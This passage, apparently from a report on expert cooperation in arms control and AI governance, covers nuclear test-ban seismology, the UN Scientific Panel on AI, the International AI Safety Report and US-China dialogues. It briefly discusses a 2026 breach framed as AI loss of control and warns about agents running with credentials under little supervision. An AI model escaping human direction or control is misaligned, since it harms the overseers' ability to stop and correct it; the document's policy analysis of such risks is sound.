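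Matters got worse when Albert Latter, a physicist at the American RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban, helped present this theory to the Soviets and later wrote that he was "deeply embarrassed", because it implied that they would cheat on a massive scale.

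The presentation took place in a technical working group that met late in 1959 to examine the new data. Barth (1998) found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and the handling of data. The Americans wanted to average the readings from all stations. The Soviets wanted to leave out stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from the explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the seismic waves. Excluding those stations made the explosions look stronger and easier to detect.

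In the second week, the scientists discovered that the Russian and English texts of the 1958 report could be read as recommending different seismographs. The Americans had a seismograph built to match the Soviet reading and installed it in Oklahoma beside one of their own. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the Soviet-style instrument recorded the earthquake's first movement less clearly. The Soviet scientists still rejected the Nevada data because the instruments used to collect it did not match the report exactly.

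The group broke up on 18 December after 21 meetings, and each delegation attached its own conclusions to a short procedural report. The British mostly sided with the Americans but disagreed with them about the number of earthquakes, which suggests that some of the dispute came from honest uncertainty. Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the American delegates, told Congress the following spring that good counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. The uncertainty in extending those counts to the whole world was larger than the change the Nevada data had made.

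Scientists tried once more in May 1960, when seismologists from both sides met to coordinate their research. The Soviets described a substantial research programme. Then a US-Soviet summit in Paris collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane. On 27 May, Tsarapkin announced that the Soviet Union saw no need for such research on its territory, and the Soviet scientists had to take back what they had told their colleagues two weeks earlier. By 1962, US officials no longer wanted separate meetings of scientists because they doubted that scientists could stay out of politics in such a political setting.

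The two governments were still haggling over inspections in early 1963, when the United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered two or three. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could do most of its monitoring from outside the other's territory. Underground tests stayed legal, and nuclear states carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

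The alarming estimate of 1959 turned out to be wrong. Richards and Zavales point to three errors behind it. Romney assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, whereas the modern figure is about 7,500. He also underestimated how weak a signal the proposed network could detect. The third error concerned the link between a bomb's yield and its magnitude, for which he apparently used the formula

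magnitude = 3.9 + ⅔ × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

By this formula, a magnitude of 4.75 means about 19 kilotons. Later data put the figure at about 10 kilotons for a typical test in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, because signal strength depends on the surrounding rock. Romney had estimated that seismologists could not distinguish hundreds of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year from a five-kiloton explosion, but by the early 1970s that number was about zero.

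Better seismology might not have produced a full ban in 1963. Jacobson and Stein question whether the US Senate would have ratified even the full ban that Washington itself was proposing by then. They also fault the American scientists of 1958 for letting their hopes for a more orderly world influence their advice about what monitoring could do. Scientists may have been too confident in 1958 and were certainly too pessimistic in 1959. In both years, politicians treated a provisional estimate as a settled fact.

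The dispute did at least bring funding for better science. Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national support. A government panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on improvements, and Congress provided roughly that much. One result was a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations, which also helped geologists work out the theory of plate tectonics.

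### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists continued to meet occasionally in Geneva alongside the disarmament talks. After one of these meetings, in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that one-off meetings would never lead to anything concrete. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian seismologist who took part, says they wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate and a consistent agenda. The Geneva disarmament conference set up such a group, the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), on 22 July 1976.

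The group's task was to specify an international system for exchanging seismic data, with a network of stations, communication links and data centres. It had no authority to negotiate a ban or decide how many inspections a country should accept. Experts from 27 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, attended at least one of its first four sessions. The members first planned on paper, then tested their plans in three worldwide trials, GSETT-1, -2 and -3.

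During GSETT-1 in 1984, stations sent only short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, mostly over the World Meteorological Organization's communication system. The group had first designed the exchange for the telex links of the 1970s, which carried about 80 bits a second, far too little for full recordings.

In GSETT-2, countries also shared the recordings themselves. From 22 April to 9 June 1991, 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 consecutive data days to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area. According to the group's own summary (Conference on Disarmament, 1991), the communication links worked well, but about 20% of the signal reports arrived late, and analysts could match fewer than half of all the reports to an event. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up many small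 European quarry blasts while covering Africa and South America thinly. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four centres, though the centres were meant to be working from the same data.

The group replaced the four centres with one for GSETT-3. The trial began on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty, and ran until February 2000. The plan called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. About a year in, 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations, according to *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), a paper by the group's scientific secretary, who worked at the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR. A single centre with an international staff could handle the load. Recruiting countries had been harder and slower than expected, and many needed money or technical help from others.

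The treaty's designers adopted much of this arrangement. Its seismic system has 50 primary stations that send data continuously, 120 auxiliary stations that send data on request, and one international data centre. Most of the proposed primary stations were already taking part in GSETT-3. By coincidence, the total of 170 stations is close to the number of land posts Penney proposed in 1958. The treaty added networks for sound waves in air and water and for radioactive particles, which the group had not tested.

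As late as 1991, the group had not taken up how to decide whether a particular event was an earthquake or a bomb, although its members called this crucial for governments. The treaty leaves that judgment to the member states, and the data centre supplies them with the evidence. This division of labour kept the experts away from the kind of question that had wrecked the talks of 1959.

The scientists' work did not bring about the treaty by itself. The group delivered its first report in March 1978, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a full ban, but those negotiations failed. Governments agreed on a ban only after the Cold War had ended. When they were ready, they had a tested design to work from, and they finished the treaty in under three years.

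The treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring system operates anyway, and it detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017.

### Pugwash and the 1986 seismic project

Scientists also worked on the test ban without a government mandate. The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists first met in July 1957, brought together researchers from both blocs as private individuals. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that could record earthquakes on Soviet soil without foreign staff. Khrushchev offered to accept three of them that December. The US government did not think the stations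 could replace inspections, so the proposal did not change the 1963 treaty.

In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that American seismologists could set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The first station was recording by July. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests at the time, and when it resumed them in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their equipment during explosions. Even so, the Soviet government, which had treated inspectors as spies for three decades, had let foreign scientists work near its most secret installations. In 1988 the two governments themselves measured explosions at each other's test sites.

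Scholars give these contacts limited credit. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such networks of scientists influenced Soviet policy on testing, especially when they had access to the top leader. Kai-Henrik Barth, the historian of the 1959 talks, later described the scientists of the 1986 project as "catalysts". That description seems about right, since Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted a test ban and could gain from showing that the Soviet Union would accept monitoring. The project made an existing policy more credible abroad, but it did not persuade the Reagan administration to stop testing.

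### How far the comparison with AI goes

Writers on AI often cite nuclear precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so and found that they repeatedly acknowledge the same differences between the two fields. Several of these differences are directly relevant to the test ban.

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so a seismograph in Norway can record a test in Kazakhstan whether or not the state responsible cooperates. Training a dangerous AI model produces no comparable signal. Some researchers propose monitoring the specialised chips that training requires, since these are physical objects, but chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. Anyone who obtains a finished model can also copy it, and remote sensors would not detect the copying. An AI agreement would therefore depend on access from the start, whereas the test-ban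 negotiators could treat tests that were detectable from abroad separately from those that required inspections.

In 1958, scientists on both sides also measured explosions in the same unit, the kiloton, though they could disagree about whether a signal came from an explosion of five kilotons or twenty. AI experts have no comparable unit for how dangerous a model is.

States also controlled the nuclear test data, but for a new Geneva conference on AI, a government would have to borrow many of its best-informed experts from competing companies.

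Of the differences between monitoring nuclear tests and testing AI, speed may be the hardest to overcome. The Group of Scientific Experts worked for eight years before its first worldwide trial and almost twenty before there was a treaty. It could work this slowly because earthquakes behaved the same way in 1996 as in 1976, so every year of data improved the system. AI models change within months, so if two countries spent eight years perfecting a test, the models it was designed for would no longer be in use.

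Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, since a precedent can also show what to avoid. The dispute over the 20 to 100 earthquakes is an example. Any method of checking an AI agreement will raise some false alarms, and each may lead to a request to inspect a foreign company. Experts can estimate how many there will be, but governments need to decide beforehand how many they can tolerate and what happens when the estimate changes, neither of which they had decided in 1958.

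The group's methods also seem easier to borrow than its timetable. Its members ran trials on real data and published what had gone wrong. An AI counterpart could have institutes in several countries examine the same model separately and compare their results. The institutes would probably disagree at first, as the four data centres did in 1991. The body would have to repeat the exercise with each new generation of models, so its lasting products would be a procedure for revising tests quickly and a staff experienced in doing so together.

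## Scientific panels and government-backed expert groups

The Group of Scientific Experts collected new seismic data. Most international expert bodies on AI use fewer resources by reviewing research that others have published and reporting what it supports. Their usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and people who design or criticise AI panels often compare them with it.

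### The climate model

*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, describes how governments and scientists share the work at the IPCC. A plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, the experts' roles, and how the panel prepares and approves its reports. Governments appoint the leadership that applies these rules and help define the questions. Scientists assess the evidence and write the drafts. Governments review the drafts and then approve a short summary for policymakers, but the scientists remain responsible for the conclusions. Oweke works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

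Governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, call this the IPCC's most serious independence problem, because it lets states influence the wording of the science. Approval also helps in later negotiations, because a government that has accepted a sentence about sea levels will find it awkward to dispute it there. The process takes time and sometimes weakens how findings are stated, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

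A full IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and assessments by the equivalent body for biodiversity take about three. Both timetables are too slow for assessing AI. A seven-year assessment that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would come out in late 2029.

### Forty members and a yearly report

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote on 26 August 2025. A temporary UN advisory body had proposed the panel in 2024, and governments committed to it in the Global Digital Compact that September. The founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one summary report a year, which the panel presents at the UN Global Dialogue, and shorter thematic briefs whenever the panel thinks them necessary. The panel reviews existing research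 and may not cover military uses of AI. Its co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year.

An open call for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries in the autumn of 2025, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, as Business Standard reported in *New AI panel to give insights on opportunities, risks and impacts* (2026). The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, with two members each from the United States and China.

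Governments therefore chose the panel's members, but they do not approve what the members write. The panel can publish every year mainly because it does not need this approval, which is the final step for IPCC reports.

The panel is less permanent than the FAQ's phrase "standing United Nations mechanism" suggests. The first members' terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027. The panel also has no guaranteed budget of its own and relies on existing UN resources and voluntary donations.

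### The vote of February 2026

The United States had let the panel's founding resolution pass without a vote, but it requested a recorded vote when the list of members came before the General Assembly on 12 February 2026. The list was approved by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 member states did not take part. China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies all voted in favour.

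The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and leave alone the technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer reported that Washington also would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members.

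The first of these arguments does not apply well to the panel, which summarises research and may not prescribe policy, so nobody cedes authority to it. The complaint about selection is stronger. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but outsiders still cannot tell why one computer scientist got a seat and another did not.

Other governments had narrower reservations. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned Sberbank. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue". In June, India said in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs* (Parvathaneni, 2026) that the panel should give AI's opportunities as much attention as its risks and should not become a place for political negotiation.

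Two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder, serve on the panel despite their government's vote. They can help make the panel's work scientifically sound but cannot commit the US government to accepting it.

### Independent of whom?

While drafting the resolution, governments argued about what the panel should be independent from. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance, along with a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries, by Oweke's account, "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke represented one of the two sides, but the resolution is consistent with this account because it gives governments no role in drafting or approving the reports.

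The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed that a committee of experts write the annual report and that a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. A state that disagreed could then have recorded its objection without changing the text, whereas under the arrangement governments adopted, it can ignore a finding it dislikes.

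Nearly everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from technology companies. An earlier United Nations draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the final resolution requires disclosure when they apply and throughout their service. Even so, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists them at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

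Companies employ many of the people who understand the technology, especially frontier AI, and this is the usual defence of including their staff. But none of the panel's 40 members lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. Google DeepMind and Meta do build large models, though the DeepMind member's work includes healthcare, and a company scientist presumably cannot share anything the employer wants kept secret. The panel has therefore accepted a conflict of interest but gained only part of the inside knowledge that might justify it.

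In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations of interest for the panel's individual members. They stress that this is not evidence that companies have captured the panel. Practice elsewhere varies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to follow the European Medicines Agency's approach and to have a conflict-of-interest committee that can tell a member to stand aside.

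The UN itself is the third body that could control the panel. At the first meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres told the members that they were independent of every institution, "including the United Nations" (United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Governments wanted this independence because, as Oweke describes it, UN agencies compete for mandates and a shrinking pool of donations, and sometimes give governments self-serving advice about procedure. Member states therefore wanted logistical help from across the UN system and did not want its digital technology office to run the secretariat alone.

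That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI credits nine rapporteurs from UN bodies and three people from the United Nations University who helped with editing and drafting. The three answered to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. Tucker and colleagues would still prefer a formal separation because the office has its own policy aims.

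The critics also object to how the panel names its donors. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, paid for or supported the work, but the report gives no amounts or conditions. A pooled fund would make it harder to connect a government's money with a particular report. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, wanted the panel to exist and sat on the advisory body that proposed it.

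### The missing rulebook

The IPCC's member states wrote its rules of procedure. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and, in Oweke's account, adopted a vague resolution because it was politically convenient. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to devise the working methods while also producing the first report. Most panel members knew little about UN procedure.

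A week after that report appeared, Tucker and colleagues found no explanation of how members had assessed evidence, ranked topics or settled disagreements. They noted that the report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gave much less attention to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. Some of the best-known members also research frontier AI and catastrophic risk. A reader cannot tell whether the panel judged these subjects most important or happened to include people who study them.

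The charge of imbalance is only partly fair, since security is one of the report's seven domains and others cover the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. The complaint about method is harder to answer. In February, before the panel had met, Britain had asked for published procedures.

### A report in six weeks

The members first met online on 3 March 2026. They elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They then held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa said at the launch on 1 July that they wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half and that its figures run through May.

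Ressa explained how 40 people from different fields had agreed on a text. The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, which pushed the group towards middle positions. She therefore described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. Members affirm broad agreement but do not have to endorse every point.

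A minimum that experts agree on is useful to negotiators. If scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran accept a finding, a delegate who disputes it will be expected to explain why. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the report's true value lay in how quickly experts from different countries had agreed on several core issues. But the panel is also supposed to record disagreement, and Tucker and colleagues think it downplayed too much of it.

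The report does identify areas where the panel cannot draw confident conclusions, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how much it helps non-state groups make biological weapons, and whether governance measures work in practice. It explains that productivity forecasts diverge because economists make different assumptions about how fast businesses will adopt AI and what new work will appear. On biological weapons, it says only that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. It does not say whether all the members shared that uncertainty or whether some were worried and others sceptical, and a government would prepare differently in the two cases.

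Critics also question the panel's reliance on evidence from AI developers. The report warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about capabilities rest heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. The panel had few alternatives. Bengio said at the launch that most of the money in AI is private and that independent studies need much more investment. The panel could still have marked which findings came from companies with a commercial interest in them.

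The haste shows in small errors. The report lists an "OECD–general purpose AI partnership" among existing forums, but no such body exists. The name is apparently a misreading of GPAI, the abbreviation of the Global Partnership on AI. The bibliography also lists the same *Science* article on flattering chatbots under two consecutive numbers. Neither error would mislead a minister, but an IPCC-style review would probably have caught both, and similar haste with a number could do real harm, as the seismologists' estimates did in 1959.

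The list of forums is relevant to the claim that the world lacks platforms for AI experts. It covers the AI summits, several conferences, standards bodies, the network of AI safety institutes and the industry's Frontier Model Forum. The panel judged each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc", called for more sustained processes, and described a UN-based platform as a promising option. Its assessment supports the weak form of the claim, though a UN body was again judging the UN's competitors, and "ad hoc" is an odd description of a permanent standards committee. Its praise for a UN-based platform also comes close to the kind of recommendation the panel says it does not make.

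### A brief on a current incident

The panel's second product was a thematic brief on the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. The panel released it on 21 September, less than three months after the breach.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring either. It concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably keep agents under control. It also examines practices that AI developers could learn from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

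The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. American and Chinese officials could use that wording to decide what belongs in their incident channel. They would still need a measure of severity, because the definition does not distinguish an agent that a technician shuts down after an hour from one that nobody can shut down.

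The panel published the brief quickly, but as an advance unedited version, and Oweke points out that thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel also lacks the investigative powers of an aviation authority, which can seize a flight recorder. Nothing in the founding resolution entitles it to OpenAI's logs, so it has to rely on what the companies and outside researchers choose to release.

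### The International AI Safety Report

A second assessment, the International AI Safety Report, predates the UN panel. The governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 asked for it, and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology minister, commissioned Bengio to produce it. An interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out before the Seoul summit in 2024. Full reports followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. All three cover only general-purpose AI.

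The procedure for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lies between the IPCC's and the UN panel's. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its Expert Advisory Panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts, led by Bengio, contributed to the report and together had full discretion over its content. Governments thus have a recognised way to comment but no veto. Developing countries wanted a similarly loose link at the UN and did not get it, though here only states that nominated a representative have such a link.

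Like the UN panel, the report makes no policy recommendations, but it can still include warnings. On 20 February 2026, Bengio told a session of the New Delhi summit, attended by Singapore's digital minister, that the main new risk since the previous year was AI agents that run for long periods with access to passwords and the internet, under less human supervision (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026)). Hugging Face was breached five months later. The experts had identified the right risk in time, but their report could not make companies tighten their security.

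Bengio now leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the two reports also overlap in content. The UN panel's central idea is an "evidence dilemma", in which governments have to decide before the evidence is complete because waiting for it may make them too late. The panel cites the Safety Report both for this idea and for its judgement that current governance measures are fragmented and insufficient. When the two reports agree, negotiators are therefore not getting two independent opinions.

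The UN panel says in its FAQ that it fills a gap no existing body addresses, and contrasts its continuing work with "one-off reports". The Safety Report, however, has appeared every year since 2024. A better argument for the panel is that it covers farming, schools, jobs and minority languages, which the Safety Report mostly omits, and that every UN member state had a say in appointing it. A health ministry in Senegal, for example, may need the panel's findings more than further analysis of frontier models.

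Having two reports also provides some protection if one is weakened or ends. The General Assembly could weaken the UN panel in 2027, and the Safety Report depends on a summit series with no permanent secretariat. Bengio's double role probably saves effort, but it gives one scientist unusual influence over what governments read, which is another reason to publish how the members reach their conclusions.

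### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France proposed at the G7 summit of 2018, began in June 2020 with 14 countries and the European Union, and had 29 members by the end of 2022. Governments sat on its council, while experts from universities, companies and civil society worked in four groups covering responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported them. The experts did research and also worked on practical projects, which assessment panels do not do.

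The OECD had hosted the partnership's secretariat from the start, and in July 2024 the two merged their AI work. The combined partnership consisted of the OECD's members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, for a total of 44 countries.

The arrangement offers continuity that the summits lack. Its experts have a permanent secretariat and a direct route to ministries, and they can improve their work over several years. Such a body can also produce shared definitions, such as the OECD's distinction between AI incidents and hazards. These definitions are among the hardest parts of the groundwork to agree on.

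China does not belong to the partnership, whose founders wanted members with shared democratic values. This makes agreement easier but leaves out the country that built about a third of the world's notable AI models in 2025. Chinese officials had no part in writing the OECD's definitions and have no obligation to use them, though they may find them sensible. The United States and China could adopt the wording for their incident channel, but would have to negotiate it as if it were new.

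### What negotiators get from an assessment

An assessment saves delegates from arguing about facts that scientists on both sides accept. It also shows them which questions nobody can answer yet, so they can avoid basing a treaty on a guess. Smaller states gain most, because a country without its own AI specialists receives the same report on the same day as the United States. With a private briefing, it would have to rely on whoever gave the briefing.

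Assessments are a poor way to exchange confidential information because the panel members' names are public and their work ends in a public report. An engineer who knows of an unpublished flaw in a company's safety tests has little reason to describe it there, and the panel would have trouble using the information if it could not cite the source.

These bodies also cannot run experiments. The UN panel is mandated to synthesise existing research, so it can only record a gap where researchers have published nothing. For example, it has found that evidence on whether governance measures work is thin, but it cannot commission trials to improve that evidence. Groups that want to decide what to study next have to do so elsewhere, as the Singapore Consensus did.

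The panel also deliberately left out bargaining options. At the July launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role and would politicise the science. An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had spent its early years explaining the science of climate change, and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. People who had watched the disputes over the IPCC's summaries had advised the panel to keep the two separate.

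Ressa added that this restraint makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. It had not persuaded the US government, which voted against the panel before its members had written anything. It may still help American and Chinese scientists keep working together, since neither group has to defend a policy its government opposes.

A panel that publishes its conclusions cannot help officials test possible bargains in private, so somebody else has to work these out. The test-ban talks, for example, needed bargains over how many inspections each side would accept, what it would want in return, and which wording both governments might agree to.

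The General Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's mandate, so the panel cannot even supply evidence on it. A team that wanted to turn the Shenzhen promise about human involvement in military decisions into a workable rule would have to look elsewhere for experts.

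## Unofficial dialogues between experts of rival countries

People who want to discuss military AI, or to test a bargain before any government commits to it, usually have to do so in an unofficial dialogue. Think tanks and universities in the United States and China have run several on AI since 2019. In one of the best known, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing hold private talks on AI and national security and publish little of what participants say. In another, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, prominent computer scientists meet for a few days to write a public statement.

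### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at its annual World Peace Forum. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the centre, about regular talks. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States* (2025), a recorded panel discussion. The first round took place in October 2019. Fu led it with John Allen, then president of Brookings and a retired general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, according to the South China Morning Post.

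Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, said on the same panel that its founders worried about talk of an AI arms race at a time when the two countries had little trust in each other and rarely discussed the subject. They started with only two countries because they thought norms on nuclear weapons had emerged between the superpowers first and then spread.

Two private donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. With private money, organisers do not have to ask either government for a budget. But donors have their own aims. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining billionaire who founded Minderoo, wants armed forces to adopt the principle of "no harm to citizens". Organisers also have to show donors that the talks achieve something, so they may overstate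 their successes.

The teams meet in neutral countries, sometimes on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference, and they met online during the pandemic. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, or about two a year, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

Membership has been fairly steady, though Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, later took over the American team. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese team, plus "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Most of the 17 are specialists in international relations or security. Two are retired senior colonels, and one runs a laboratory on how people work with computers. None of the 17 lists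 an AI company as an employer, which fits Xu and Sun's observation that such dialogues have few industry experts. In May 2026, however, Xiao and a director from Alibaba's research institute discussed what industry could add to such dialogues, in Tsinghua CISS's podcast episode *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026).

Xiao said the teams had worked on three tasks: identifying security risks, looking for common rules on military AI, and compiling a glossary. The talks on military AI covered topics such as how a weapon identifies its target and what data its developers train it on. Ryan Hass, the former US official who criticised the Geneva talks, told Brookings that some meetings seem to achieve nothing and then the talks suddenly become much more productive.

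### Glossaries and scenarios

The participants found early on that they used the same words to mean different things. By February 2023 the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms for a glossary and the American side 42. A year later, in Munich, the teams discussed the first six, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality".

Tsinghua CISS counted 25 terms with a "joint interpretation", but Brookings explained that for the first six, each team collected what its own government's agencies had published and the two teams compared the results, without trying to write shared definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* describes "parallel glossaries", one by each country's experts. The teams published the first set in August 2024. At the next Munich meeting, they exchanged 20 terms about AI risks and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's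 *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

With a parallel glossary, an American and a Chinese officer could still classify the same weapon differently, so negotiators will eventually need a shared definition. But the officers would know beforehand that they would disagree, and a diplomat drafting a text could avoid or define the disputed word. The work is slow, and the teams had been meeting for more than four years when they discussed those first six terms.

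DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes similar trouble with terminology in a separate US-Chinese dialogue. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said the two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. For instance, the Americans said "system" where the Chinese used a word that translates as "platform".

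That group also ran role-play exercises. In one, a weapon belonging to one of two invented countries, Blue-Land and Green-Land, hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The country responsible has to persuade its rival that an algorithm failed and that nobody ordered the attack. The players concluded that nobody would believe this unless the country had already done extensive work on safety standards and openness. A former senior US official in the group called the exercise an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles. The group went on to draft guidelines for testing military AI. These included standards for investigating accidents, so that the other side could trust that a faulty weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed.

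This account comes only from Americans and makes them look good, though they admitted that the talks could go badly. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested that 75% safety would be enough and asked whether the cost was "one dead American". The former official was unsure whether this was a joke.

Members of the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have published some of their own thinking about accidents. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides a crisis involving military AI into four phases: a technical failure or a government's decision starts it, a weapon or other system acts, the action does harm, and the injured state responds. Governments cannot prepare for every such crisis, so they need a way to rank them. The usual measure is

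risk = probability × seriousness.

However, there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. Sisson therefore suggests either counting the scenarios in which a given kind of system could cause a crisis or starting with the systems closest to deployment.

Two colleagues replied to Sisson in the same publication. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua preferred to combine the methods and warned that in many systems nominally under human control, the person only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. Kahl listed eight possible measures, including advance notice of exercises with AI-enabled weapons and a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

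### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first of these dialogues in October 2023. Two of its organisers later founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series and takes no money from companies that develop AI. The forum became independent of the research organisation FAR.AI in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

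The scientists meet for up to four days, agree on a statement and sign it. At several meetings, they then presented the statement to officials or company executives. The series has more technical and industry participants than the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. Signatories have included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, the head of research at ByteDance and a researcher at Anthropic.

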